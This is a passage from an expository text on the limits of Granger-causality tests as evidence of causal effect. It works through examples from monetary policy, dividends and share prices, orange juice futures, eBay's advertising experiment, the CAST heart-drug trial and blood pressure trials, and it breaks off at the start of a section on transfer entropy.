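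Sims thought that investors might be reacting to news about future profits. If they expect investment to become less profitable, they cut back, and in his account interest rates rise before output falls. The money supply then adjusts passively. Cagan doubted that investors could see that far ahead and preferred an explanation that the economist Bennett McCallum gave in 1983. If the Federal Reserve sets policy through an interest rate, the money supply adds little to the information about policy already contained in that rate. Monetary policy could therefore still be moving output. Either explanation would account for money's disappearance from the forecast.

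The result was also fragile. Cagan ran a similar regression on quarterly data from 1951 to mid-1987 and found that money was highly significant. After he added an interest rate, money was still significant at the 3.5% level, but including money made only a small difference to the forecast errors.

### Why similar tests disagreed

By the late 1980s, economists using nearly the same postwar data had reached opposite conclusions about whether money helped predict output. Stock and Watson tried to explain why in *Interpreting the Evidence on Money-Income Causality* (1989). They used monthly US data from January 1959 to December 1985 on industrial production, wholesale prices, the interest rate on 90-day Treasury bills and M1, a narrow measure of money.

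Money growth drifted upward over the period, but output growth did not. Stock and Watson found that raw money growth predicted output growth poorly, but that the deviation of money growth from its trend predicted it better. The table gives their p-values when the equation includes the past twelve months of money growth. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if past money growth did not help predict output growth. Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

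| Series in the equation | Raw money growth, to 1985 | Detrended money growth, to 1985 | Detrended money growth, to September 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and money | 0.082 | 0.003 | 0.062 |
| Output, money and prices | 0.115 | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| Output, money, prices and interest rate | 0.141 | 0.037 | 0.375 |

An economist who removed the trend from money growth would conclude that money Granger-caused output, while one who used raw money growth would conclude that it did not. The number of lags also mattered. With all four series and raw money growth, cutting the lags of money from twelve months to six lowered the p-value from 0.141 to 0.029. According to Stock and Watson, most of the predictive information is in the first six months, so the later lags reduce the test's power.

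Some of the disagreement arose because many researchers used the levels of the series, which drift without returning to a fixed average, but wrongly judged the results by the standard F-distribution. This made money look more significant than it was. In one four-variable test, the standard calculation gives a p-value of 0.017, and the corrected one gives 0.14.

Stock and Watson concluded that money helped predict output over the full period, even with an interest rate in the equation, but the last column shows how much this depends on the 1980s. They also warned that their result need not reflect the effects of monetary policy, because M1 includes deposits that private banks create and the surprises in a vector autoregression may mix several kinds of shock. Hendry's distinction between the full process and a fitted model applies here, because all these researchers were studying the same economy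 but testing different models of it.

### How a policy rule distorts the test

Even with the right trends and lags, the test depends on how the central bank behaves. Tobin pointed out that the monetarists themselves accused the Federal Reserve of supplying money on demand, letting the money supply grow when business expanded and shrink when it slackened. If so, much of the association between money and income reflected the Federal Reserve's responses to business conditions. Tobin compared this association to a close historical relation between national income and shoe sales, from which nobody would conclude that the government could make income grow by 4% a year by making shoe production grow at the same rate.

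Suppose that firms borrow as soon as they receive orders, d, and produce the goods a month later. Bank lending creates deposits, and the central bank lets this happen, so

money(t) = d(t) and output(t+1) = d(t) + e(t+1),

where d and the other influences on output, e, are independent over time and have variance 1. The error variance in forecasting output is 2 from its own past and 1 with money included. Output's past is no help in forecasting money. A Granger test would therefore find one-way causation from money to output, although money does nothing in this economy except reveal the orders.

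Sims showed in 1989 that a less obvious rule has a similar effect. In his model, monetary policy has almost no influence on output, but money still appears to cause income because the central bank raises interest rates when money grows faster.

A central bank can also use an instrument so well that the data don't show its effect. *Monetary Policy Analysis Is Hard* (2017), a blog post that draws on the economist Nick Rowe, compares the Federal Reserve to a driver who uses the gas pedal to keep a car at a steady speed. If the driver offsets every disturbance exactly, the pedal's position doesn't help to predict the car's speed.

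A thermostat shows the same thing in numbers. Let T(t) be the difference between the temperature of a house and its target at the start of hour t. During the hour, the heating adds H(t) degrees and the cold outside removes C(t). The house also keeps 80% of any existing difference:

T(t+1) = 0.8·T(t) + H(t) − C(t) + E(t+1).

E is an unpredictable disturbance, such as someone opening a door. Assume that C and E are independent over time, with variances of 4 and 1. The thermostat reads the temperature, has a perfect forecast of the cold, and sets

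H(t) = C(t) − 0.8·T(t).

Substituting this into the equation for the house gives T(t+1) = E(t+1). Here are four hours of it:

| Hour | Temperature difference at start | Cold removes | Heating adds | Disturbance | Temperature difference at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 5 | 4.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 |

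Including the past heating leaves the error variance in forecasting the temperature at 1. Adding the outdoor cold to the regression doesn't help either, unlike in the earlier furnace example, where the owner's random adjustments revealed the furnace's effect. The latest temperature reading, however, reduces the error variance in forecasting the heating from 4.64 to 4. An analyst would conclude that the temperature drives the heating and that the heating has no effect on the temperature.

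But each extra degree of heating makes the house one degree warmer an hour later. If someone locks the heating at its average setting, the temperature's variance rises from 1 to 5 / (1 − 0.64), or about 13.9.

In *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* (1984), Buiter proved results of this kind for economic models in which people form expectations about policy. Granger objected that real governments make mistakes and don't control their instruments perfectly. Buiter replied in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* (1986), where he added random errors to the government's control and found that the instrument still failed to Granger-cause its target.

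Buiter says that this holds whatever the delays in the system, but Granger's objection is partly right. In Buiter's equations, the instrument affects its target within the same period. If it acts a period later, a random error in setting the instrument appears in the data before it affects the target, so including the instrument improves the forecast. Suppose the thermostat makes random errors of variance 1. The error variance in forecasting the temperature is 2 if the forecast leaves out the heating, 1.8 if it includes the heating, and 1 if it also includes the outdoor cold. The test can therefore detect a powerful instrument if the controller's errors are large enough, but when the controller is skilful, a negative result is very weak evidence about the instrument's power.

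### From forecasting income to steering it

Buiter quotes Granger's 1980 remark that "controllability is a much deeper property than causality". To predict the effect of a new policy, an economist needs to know which relations would still hold after the change. Sims traces the idea to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1943 described an intervention as replacing one equation of a model while the others continue to hold. For monetary policy, the intervention replaces the equation that describes how the central bank behaves.

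A forecasting equation usually mixes that behaviour with the response of the economy. In the example with orders, one more unit of money predicts one more unit of output. If the central bank starts to fix the quantity of money regardless of orders, that coefficient falls to zero, although firms fill their orders just as before. In the house, the current temperature doesn't help to predict the next one while the thermostat is working. Once someone locks the heating, 80% of any difference in temperature carries over to the next hour. In both examples the forecasting equation changes because the rule has changed, which is the difficulty that Hendry raised.

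This problem affects negative conclusions too. Sims wrote in 1980 that a monetarist rule would have had little real effect. Leamer objected that no vector autoregression could support such a claim without a theory of how the economy would respond to the rule.

Economists therefore began to look for changes in policy that were not responses to the state of the economy. In 1986 Sims assumed that interest rates affect private investment only after a delay, because decisions take time, and that the Federal Reserve can't respond to output or prices within the same quarter, because it doesn't have the figures yet. With some further assumptions about the demand for money, this allowed him to separate unexpected policy changes from other shocks. An unexpected tightening raised interest rates, reduced output and the money supply, and slowly lowered prices. Many later studies of other countries and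 periods found the same pattern. But Sims acknowledges that he chose his assumptions partly because they gave reasonable-looking responses, so the plausibility of the results is not independent evidence for the assumptions.

Romer and Romer used the historical record to identify six occasions after the Second World War when the Federal Reserve, in effect, set out to cause a recession to reduce inflation. Unemployment rose by two percentage points on average after these decisions. Their method is closer to an experiment than a Granger test is, because it uses evidence about why policy changed. But the timing wasn't random, because the Federal Reserve acted when inflation was a problem, and whatever had caused the inflation might also have raised unemployment.

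Romer and Romer concluded that these six shocks accounted for a considerable share of postwar fluctuations, whereas Sims found that unexpected policy changes explained only a modest share of the variation in output. Monetary policy could still be powerful even if Sims's lower figure is right. In the house with the perfect thermostat, errors in the heating explain none of the variation in temperature, but turning the heating off would soon make the house cold.

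## Share prices, dividends and weather forecasts

People often act on what they expect to happen. They carry umbrellas before it rains, and investors buy shares before a company pays a larger dividend. The expectation comes before the action, as a cause should, but data sets usually record only the action and the later event. An analyst who uses a test based on time order can therefore mistake the action for the cause of the event.

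### The weatherman at gunpoint

Leamer's example is weather forecasts, which regularly precede the weather and help to predict it, though few people think they cause it. A defender of Granger's definition can reply that the test should include all the data that the weatherman uses. Once it includes the air pressure, wind and cloud readings, the forecast adds nothing to the prediction, so the test no longer counts it as a cause.

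This reply is open to Leamer's objection that choosing the variables already requires a causal theory. People broadly agree on one for the weather, but economists don't agree on one for money and income. Leamer lists studies that added no other variables, some that added unemployment, wages and prices, and some that added interest rates and the federal budget. In his view, it takes theory, not more work on the two series, to decide whether money is more like a forecast or more like "a low-pressure system to the west".

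Granger conceded much of Leamer's point in a 1988 paper that Maziarz quotes, saying that researchers should test only variables for which they have "some prior belief that causation is, in some sense, likely".

Leamer also describes an intervention that would settle whether forecasts affect the weather, which is to force the weatherman at gunpoint to make a favourable forecast. If nobody has done this, one can look for something that already changes forecasts in a similar way. Leamer suggests the weatherman's health, since illness might change the forecasts. If the weather is the same whether the weatherman is well or ill, forecasts probably don't affect it. Seeding clouds would also change the forecasts, but it isn't a valid substitute for the gun because it affects the weather directly. Telling the good substitute from the bad one again requires knowing how the weather works.

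A regression doesn't contain this knowledge. Cochrane's *Module 10 Lecture Notes*, written for a finance course, give the example of an equation with tomorrow's temperature on the left and today's prediction of it on the right. The prediction belongs on the right because a good forecaster's errors are unrelated to the forecast, as regression requires, though students may expect the right-hand side to contain causes.

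### A price that predicts dividends

Share prices work in much the same way. Mikusheva's lecture notes *VARs* (2007) describe analysts who correctly predict that a company will pay high dividends tomorrow. People buy the share today, so its price rises before the dividends do. James Hamilton's textbook *Time Series Analysis* (1994) has a simple model in which one can work out exactly what a Granger test would find.

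Suppose that a share is worth the dividends that investors expect from it, discounted at a rate r because money received later is worth less:

P(t) = E[D(t+1)] / (1+r) + E[D(t+2)] / (1+r)² + …

P(t) is the price just after the company has paid the dividend for year t, and E[·] is what investors expect at that moment. Dividends follow the rule

D(t) = d + u(t) + δ·u(t−1) + v(t).

Here d is the average dividend. The term u(t) is news with a lasting effect, such as a two-year contract. It changes this year's dividend by u(t) and next year's by δ times u(t). The term v(t) is news that affects only one dividend, such as the sale of a spare building. Both terms average zero and are unpredictable, but investors can observe them when they happen.

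At the end of year t, investors therefore expect a dividend of d + δ·u(t) next year and d in every later year. A payment of d every year for ever is worth d/r, so the price is

P(t) = d/r + δ·u(t) / (1+r).

The price reveals the news. Solving the same equation for the previous year gives δ·u(t−1) = (1+r)·P(t−1) − (1+r)·d/r, and putting this into the rule for dividends gives

D(t) = (1+r)·P(t−1) − d/r + u(t) + v(t).

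Let the average dividend be $10, the discount rate 10% and δ 1.1. The price is then 100 + u(t), and the best forecast of the next dividend is 1.1 times the current price, minus 100. Five years might look like this, if there was no news in the year before:

| Year | Lasting news u | One-off item v | Forecast from last year's price | Dividend | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
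| 2 | +2 | −1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 102 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 99 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 101 |

If u and v each have a variance of 1, the error variance in forecasting the dividend is 2.77 using past dividends alone and 2 when past prices are added. Past dividends alone give a worse forecast because they mix the lasting news with one-off items. The price depends only on this year's news, which nobody could have predicted, so its error variance is 1 with or without past dividends. Prices therefore Granger-cause dividends but not the reverse, even though expected dividends are the only thing that moves the price in this model.

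### A buyer and a promise

Suppose that there is no lasting news this year, so the price should be $100, but a wealthy buyer pushes it up to $102. The forecasting equation gives a dividend of $12.20 next year. The company's business hasn't changed, however, so the expected dividend is still $10:

E[D(t+1) | P(t) = 102] = 12.2, while E[D(t+1) | do(P(t) = 102)] = 10.

A buyer who pays $102 for the share has overpaid. The share will bring in $110 on average next year, counting the dividend and the resale price, which is a return of 7.8% instead of 10%.

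Suppose the company makes a credible promise to add $1 to every dividend from next year on. The extra dollar a year is worth $1/0.10, or $10, so the price rises at once from $100 to $110. This intervention on dividends has a large effect on the price, even though the Granger test showed no influence of dividends on price. The test's result would be correct for an unannounced bonus of $1, paid once, which has no effect on the price afterwards because someone who buys the share after the payment doesn't receive it.

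The news u is a common cause of the price and the next dividend, and it affects the price first, much as the hidden coin affected lamp X before lamp Y. But the price responds to the news only because the news will affect later dividends. If the company announced that lasting news would no longer affect the following year's dividend, so that δ was zero, the price would stay at $100 whatever the news. Disconnecting lamp Y, by contrast, would not have affected lamp X.

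Real companies may also respond to their share prices. When the price is high, managers can raise money cheaply by selling new shares, and investing it may increase later dividends. The model assumes this doesn't happen, and finding that prices lead dividends can't show whether that assumption is right.

Economists have disagreed about real data for this reason. Marsh and Merton fitted an equation in which dividends adjust gradually to share prices, which seems to describe managers smoothing dividends. Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Interpreting Cointegrated Models*, showed that roughly the same coefficients would appear if dividends were persistent and investors priced shares almost rationally, with some lasting random noise in the prices. The fitted equation therefore does not show that managers smooth dividends, though they may well do so.

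### When investors know more than the analyst

In Hamilton's model, the price leads the dividend because investors know something the analyst doesn't. If the analyst also has a record of u, the error variance in forecasting the dividend is 2 with or without the price. Adding u is the same as adding the air pressure to the weather forecast.

The lead also vanishes if investors see only the dividends and can't tell lasting news from one-off items. The price then contains no information beyond the dividend record, so the error variance is 2.77 with or without the price. A Granger test finds no causality in either direction, yet the price still depends entirely on expected dividends. The test here measures how much investors know beyond the dividend record, which is useful for judging how well informed a market is, but it doesn't measure the effect of prices on dividends.

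Prices may also move for reasons unrelated to dividends. If random noise with a variance of 1 is added to the price each year, past prices reduce the error variance from 2.77 to only 2.45. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of this noise real share prices contain. Horwich (2024), in *Are dividends at the root of stock prices after all?*, describes earlier research arguing that prices swing too much for expected dividends to explain them. He also describes a newer study, *There Is No Excess Volatility Puzzle*, which found that later dividends can largely explain US share prices since 1929, provided that investors apply a low discount rate to news about future dividends. More noise makes past prices less useful for predicting dividends, but even a noisy price can predict dividends that it doesn't influence.

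The problem also arises outside the stock market. Maziarz gives the example of companies that foresee inflation and stock up before prices rise. Because the purchases come first, a test may indicate that they cause the inflation, even though the companies bought because they expected it.

### Orange juice and frost in Florida

Weather is a clearer example than dividends, because prices cannot influence it, whereas a sceptic can always suggest that a share price had some influence on the dividend. Mikusheva jokes that a rise in the price of orange juice Granger-causes bad weather in Florida. The market for orange juice futures, which are contracts to buy juice concentrate later at a price agreed now, comes close to providing a test of this.

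*Orange Juice and Weather* (Roll, 1984) studied this market because more than 98% of US production took place around Orlando, so the weather in one small region strongly affected supply. Traders who expect a freeze will pay more for juice before the temperature falls. According to the Economics Network, Roll found a statistically significant relation between changes in the futures price and later errors in the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts for central Florida.

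This result bears on the reply to Leamer. The official forecast is the obvious variable to include, since it summarises what professionals know about tomorrow's weather. But the price was still related to the forecast's temperature errors, presumably because traders had some information that the forecast didn't reflect. Even this sensible control would therefore have left a false causal link from juice prices to the weather. Everyone would recognise the link as false here, but only because they already know that juice prices can't cause frost.

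The opposite relation, from weather to prices, was surprisingly hard to detect. Roll found that unexpected temperatures explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in price changes, and other economists cited this as evidence that markets move for no good reason. Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2003), in *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?*, pointed out that most changes in temperature don't affect oranges. A fall from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit does no harm, while a fall from 30 to 25 can devastate the crop. When they looked at temperatures near or below freezing, the weather explained about half of the variation. The earlier regressions had included temperature but treated a one-degree change at 70 the same as one at 30, so Leamer's point about theory applies to the form of a variable as well as to its choice.

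### Surveys and surprises

If missing expectations are the problem, one remedy is to ask people what they expect, as Leamer recommended. He imagined the objection as a cartoon of himself pestering a squirrel about whether it is gathering nuts because winter is coming, but he thought people were "a bit more introspective than squirrels".

His example is a tax credit for investment. Companies would have hurried to invest if they had expected an earlier credit to end soon, but taken their time if they had expected it to last. An economist who sees only the investment figures can't tell a small, fast response from a large, slow one, so can't predict what a new credit would do. Interviews about how long companies had expected the credit to last would help separate the two.

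Surveys can be poor measures of expectations. Maziarz describes a test of expectations about inflation that relied on a University of Michigan survey whose questions changed over the years. Respondents said only whether they expected prices to rise, fall or stay the same, so the researcher had to turn their answers into numbers, for instance by counting "only a little higher" as 2%. Including a poor measure of expectations removes only part of the false lead, just as the instruments in Granger's 1969 example removed only part of theirs.

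Another approach is to find the moment when expectations changed. As Frydman and coauthors explain, investors should already have allowed for anything predictable, so prices should move on news. If investors expect a dividend of $10.50 and the company announces $11, the surprise is 50 cents, and the analyst can look at how the price moves over the following minutes or days. The dividend may arrive weeks later, but the analyst dates the cause by the announcement, which comes before the price change.

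The orange juice market shows how concentrated such news can be. Each October the US Department of Agriculture publishes its first forecast of the season's orange crop, and Boudoukh and colleagues found that this day accounted for more than 40% of the variance of autumn price changes. For shares, Pettenuzzo, Sabbatucci and Timmermann (2019), in *Cash Flow News and Stock Price Dynamics*, used individual companies' dividend announcements, dated to the day. They separated lasting changes from jumps and temporary shocks, which is close to separating u from v in Hamilton's model, and found that the lasting part strongly predicted later dividend growth.

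Precise timing makes it much less likely that the price change produced the news, but it doesn't make the announcement an intervention. Companies tend to raise dividends when their managers expect good profits, so investors may be reacting to what the announcement reveals about the business. If a court or a new owner forced the same company to pay the same extra 50 cents out of borrowed money, the price might not rise.

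## Advertising and irregular heartbeats: two predictors tested by experiment

Researchers probably can't make randomly chosen companies pay larger dividends, but they can run this kind of experiment on some other predictors. A company can switch off its advertisements in some cities and leave them on in others, and doctors can give half of their patients a drug and the other half a placebo. Advertising comes before sales, and extra heartbeats after a heart attack often come before sudden death. People acted on both predictions for years before anyone ran a large experiment.

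### Advertising and total spending

Companies spend more on advertising in booms than in recessions. Advertising might persuade people to spend, or companies might advertise more because they are selling more. The second explanation is plausible because many firms set their advertising budgets according to sales or profits. Ashley and colleagues, including Granger, applied Granger's test to US data for 1956 to 1975 to see which way the influence ran.

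They used quarterly figures because earlier research had found that sales respond to a lasting increase in advertising almost entirely within a year, so annual figures would hide the order of events. This gave them 80 observations, of which they used the first 60 to fit their equations and the last 20 to compare forecasts. They held back the last 20 because Granger's definition is about forecasting, and a good fit shows only that someone who had known the equation at the start could have forecast well. They also wanted to guard against overfitting, since they had considered many possible equations before settling on a few.

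Their results show that this precaution mattered. The table gives the change in average squared error when they added the second series' past to an equation that already used the first series' past.

| Series to forecast | Series added | Data used for fitting, 1956–70 | New data, 1971–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Advertising 3 to 5 quarters earlier | −13% | +11% |
| Consumption | Advertising 1 quarter earlier | −2% | −5% |
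| Advertising | Past consumption | −8% | −26% |

Of the three equations, the one in the first row fit best relative to its rival, but it made forecasts of new data worse. The 5% improvement in the second row was too small to distinguish from chance. The coefficient in that row was also negative, so more advertising predicted less spending a quarter later. The researchers thought this made no economic sense until Sims pointed out that advertising might persuade people to buy durable goods sooner, leaving them with less to buy later.

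The evidence therefore favoured the view that consumption influences advertising. The evidence was fairly weak, since the 26% improvement was significant only at about the 9% level, but it agreed with what was already known about how firms set their advertising budgets.

Seasonal adjustment could have distorted the order of events. To remove regular swings such as Christmas shopping, statisticians compare each quarter with the quarters on both sides of it, so an adjusted figure for spring contains some information about the following autumn. Ashley and colleagues obtained unadjusted figures for consumption but not for advertising. They expected this mismatch to make advertising look more like a cause of consumption, so it doesn't explain why they found the reverse. They were less able to rule out a third variable that affects both series.

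The strongest relation in the data was between advertising and consumption in the same quarter. The correlation was 0.50, but it does not show the direction of causation. If an advertisement sells something within a few weeks, the sale contributes to this correlation but not necessarily to the test. Ashley and colleagues thought it implausible that the effects of advertising would disappear so quickly. Advertising could also help individual companies a great deal without changing total consumption, by moving customers from one brand to another, so a company needs different evidence to find out whether its own advertisements work.

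### eBay switches off its advertisements

Search engines sell advertisements that appear beside their ordinary results, and they usually charge the advertiser per click. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis measured the effect of these advertisements in large field experiments at eBay.

The first test concerned searches that included the word "eBay". In March 2012 the company stopped paying for advertisements on these searches at Yahoo and Microsoft but kept paying at Google, which served as the comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links in the ordinary results. eBay had not chosen the search engines at random, but such a close match is hard to explain unless people clicked the free links in place of the advertisements. Most of these people were using the search engine to reach a website they already had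 in mind.

The second test covered product searches that didn't mention eBay. For 60 days, eBay switched off its Google advertisements in about 30% of US regional markets, drawn from a random sample, and compared sales there with sales in markets where the advertisements continued.

The researchers then compared several estimates of the return on investment, which is the extra revenue minus the cost, divided by the cost. A simple regression of sales on advertising spending gave a return of more than 4,100%, or about $42 back for every dollar spent. Allowing for differences between markets and between dates reduced the estimate to about 1,600%. The experiment gave −63%, so eBay got back about 37 cents for each dollar. The 95% confidence interval, from −124% to −3%, is wide but lies far below both observational estimates.

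As Blake and colleagues explain, people who click on these advertisements are more likely to be planning a purchase already. Suppose that 1,000 people search for a product. Of these, 100 have decided to buy it from eBay and the other 900 are just looking:

| | Already planning to buy | Just looking |
|---|---|---|
| People searching | 100 | 900 |
| Click on the advertisement | 80 | 100 |
| Buy with the advertisement on | 100 | 2 |
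| Buy with the advertisement off | 100 | 0 |

Suppose both extra buyers clicked on the advertisement. Then 82 of the 180 people who clicked bought, or 46%, compared with 20 of the 820 who didn't click, or 2%. The click comes before the purchase and predicts it very well. But the advertisement raises the number of buyers only from 100 to 102, because people who already planned to buy would use a free link without it. If a click costs 50 cents and a sale earns $5, the advertisement costs $90. A manager who credits it with all 82 sales will calculate a return of 356%, but the true return, counting only the two extra sales, is −89%.

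The intention to buy is a common cause of the click and the purchase, much as an expected frost leads traders to buy orange juice before the temperature falls. The click, however, is a real step on the way to the purchase, and tracing a sale backwards would show that the buyer reached eBay through the advertisement. The sale still doesn't depend on the click, because the buyer could have got there another way. A record of the steps that led to an outcome can therefore be accurate and still mislead about what would happen without one of them.

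Although the average result obscures it, the advertisements increased purchases by new and infrequent users. Most of the money went on clicks by frequent users, whose purchases did not change. A company that few people have heard of might therefore get a much better return than eBay did. Advertisements could also have slower effects that a two-month experiment would miss.

### Extra beats and sudden death

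A heart attack damages part of the heart muscle, and survivors often have extra beats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. Most people barely notice them. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with more of these beats had about four times the mortality of other survivors. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that the beats predicted death even after researchers allowed for how well the heart was pumping. In that respect the evidence resembled a positive Granger test that included an important third variable.

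There was also a plausible mechanism. Many sudden deaths are caused by ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and stop pumping blood, and a badly timed extra beat can set it off. Doctors therefore began to prescribe encainide and flecainide, which were very good at suppressing extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989, though some took them for different rhythm problems. Earlier trials of drugs for irregular heartbeats had not shown that the drugs reduced deaths.

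To settle the question, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% on one of the drugs went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive that drug or a matching placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers had recruited 2,309 people by the end of March 1989, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%).

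The researchers planned to enrol 4,400 people and follow them for three years, and they designed their statistical test only to detect a benefit. Before any results came in, the independent board monitoring the trial's safety added a guideline for detecting harm. In September 1988 the board saw the first figures, which showed three sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, with the groups labelled only Drug X and Drug Y. It chose not to find out which group was which, because the deaths so far were only about 5% of those the researchers expected by the end of the trial. The caution was reasonable, since late reports from the clinics would have changed the figures to 10 and 22.

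By April 1989 the board knew which group was which, and the results were much worse. Among patients assigned to encainide or flecainide, 56 of 730 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the matching placebos. The average follow-up was only ten months. The board recommended stopping both drugs, although the trial had recorded just 15% of the expected events. DeMets and Friedman give the final figures, published in 1991:

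| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from an irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Death from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The totals include eight people whom doctors resuscitated, seven of them on the drugs. One year after entering the main trial, 95% of patients on placebo and 90% of those on the drugs were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

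A doctor who prescribed the drugs without a placebo group for comparison could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress went on to have about 40% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. But easy suppression was partly a sign of a healthier heart, and differences in the other recorded risk factors explained only a little of the gap.

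### The drug and the beats

It's tempting to conclude that the extra beats were harmless, like the falling barometer. The trial doesn't establish this, because chance assigned the drug and the drug then did more than one thing. Write D = 1 for the drug and D = 0 for placebo. The trial measured

P(death | do(D = 1)) − P(death | do(D = 0)).

Testing whether the irregular beats themselves cause death requires comparing P(death | do(beats suppressed)) with P(death | do(beats left alone)) while changing nothing else. A trial of the drug gives the same answer only if the drug affects survival solely through the beats.

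The figures from April 1989 show how much this leaves open. Out of every 1,000 patients, about 77 died on the drugs and 30 on placebo, so the drugs caused about 47 extra deaths. Let s be the number of deaths that suppressing the beats prevented, and h the number that the drugs caused in other ways. If the two effects simply add up,

h − s = 47.

If the beats were harmless, s is 0 and h is 47. If the beats were responsible for 20 of the 30 deaths on placebo, s is 20 and h is 67. The trial would have had the same result either way, so recruiting more patients would not have helped to determine s and h separately.

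Other evidence suggests that h was large. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that spreads through the heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) explains that in muscle short of blood, the slower signal can circle back and excite the same tissue again, which may start a dangerous rhythm. Experiments on dogs, described in the flecainide review *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, support this. In dogs with a freshly blocked heart artery, the drug set off dangerous rhythms, usually ventricular fibrillation, at concentrations that doctors aim for in patients. In dogs whose hearts had healed for a few days, it took about 20 times as much.

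The pattern of deaths in the trial fits this explanation. Heart attacks that don't produce a Q wave, a characteristic mark on the electrocardiogram, are more likely to leave living muscle that is still short of blood. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients without the Q wave and by 1.7 in patients with it. Drugs that merely failed to help would not be expected to increase the risk in either group.

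The part of the trial that continued with moricizine gave further evidence of direct harm. The researchers changed the two-week opening phase so that some patients received a placebo while others tried the drug. During that phase, 17 patients on moricizine and three on placebo died suddenly.

Beta blockers, a different type of heart drug, had the opposite result. Maloney writes that they improved survival in heart attack patients with irregular rhythms, but apparently not by suppressing extra beats. Researchers who had used beta blockers to test whether the beats were dangerous might have concluded that they were, and the inference would have been just as weak.

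DeMets and Friedman conclude that suppressing irregular heartbeats is not a valid substitute for survival when judging a treatment. Doctors need to know this because they can prescribe a drug but can't remove the beats alone. The eBay experiment is easier to interpret because switching off an advertisement removes the paid click and probably does little else to the customer, so the effect of switching it off is close to the effect of removing the click alone.

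Even for the drugs, the result applies most directly to patients like those in the trial. More than three-quarters of them had joined within 30 days of their heart attack, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Karakasis and colleagues accept the finding for such patients but argue that doctors have applied it too widely. They cite a study of people with stable coronary disease and a different rhythm disorder, in which 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of matched patients on other drugs. But the treatments were not assigned at random. Doctors have known since 1989 not to give flecainide to the sickest patients, so the low death rate may partly reflect whom they chose to treat. Matching patients on their medical records removes only the differences recorded there. Karakasis and colleagues describe this evidence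 as a source of hypotheses, not a reason to change practice.

### Blood pressure

Some predictors have done much better when researchers tested them. High blood pressure comes before many heart attacks and strokes, and for a long time researchers could suspect that it was only a sign of damaged arteries. Many trials have since randomly assigned people to drugs that lower it. *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (Canoy, Nazarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviews an analysis of 48 such trials with 344,716 participants. Each reduction of 5 mmHg in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, lowered the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 10%. The benefit was proportional to the reduction, so a fall of 10 mmHg would lower the risk by about 19%.

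These trials also tested drugs, and each drug does other things besides lowering blood pressure. But the drugs work in different ways. Some make the kidneys remove more salt and water, for example, while others relax the blood vessels. It would be a strange coincidence if their other effects all prevented heart attacks and strokes in proportion to how far the drugs lowered blood pressure. The simplest explanation is that high blood pressure itself causes some of the heart attacks and strokes.

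The exact size of the effect is still somewhat uncertain. Each trial assigned treatment at random, but the size of the reduction was not randomized across trials, so trials with large reductions may have differed in other ways from trials with small ones. Encainide and flecainide had no comparable record. The two drugs acted on the heart's electrical signal in much the same way, so both could suppress the extra beats and have the same harmful effect.

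## Logic gates and cellular automata: transfer entropy where the rules are known

Researchers can change one part of a logic gate or a cellular automaton and leave the rest alone, which doctors can't do with extra heartbeats. If they know the system's rule, they can work out exactly what any change would do and compare that with the result of a predictive measure. Much of this work concerns transfer entropy, the version of Granger causality that measures prediction in bits.

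### Transfer entropy and its conditional form

The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced the measure in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), although Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, note that econometricians had published much the same quantity in 1987. Physicists often looked for influence by computing the mutual information between one series and a delayed copy of another. Schreiber objected that this includes information the two series share only because of a common history or a common input. He counted only what X's past adds to Y's own past:

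T(X→Y) = H(Y(t) | past of Y) − H(Y(t) | past of Y, past of X).

In one of Schreiber's simulations, a chain of 100 linked sites settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The mutual information between neighbouring sites was one bit, but the transfer entropy was zero, because each site's own past was enough to predict it. Schreiber counted the zero as a success, but the sites were still linked, so disturbing one would have changed its neighbour's next value.

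If a third series Z might drive both X and Y, the analyst can include its past in both terms:

T(X→Y | Z) = H(Y(t) | past of Y, past of Z) − H(Y(t) | past of Y, past of Z, past of X).

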